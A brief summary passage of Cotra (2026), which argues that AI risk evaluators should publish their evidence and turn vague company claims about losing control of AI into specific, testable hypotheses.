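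Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Cotra also considers AI companies' current claims about losing control of AI too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove" cleanly. On this view, evaluators should spend less time auditing those claims and more time turning specific worries into testable hypotheses.
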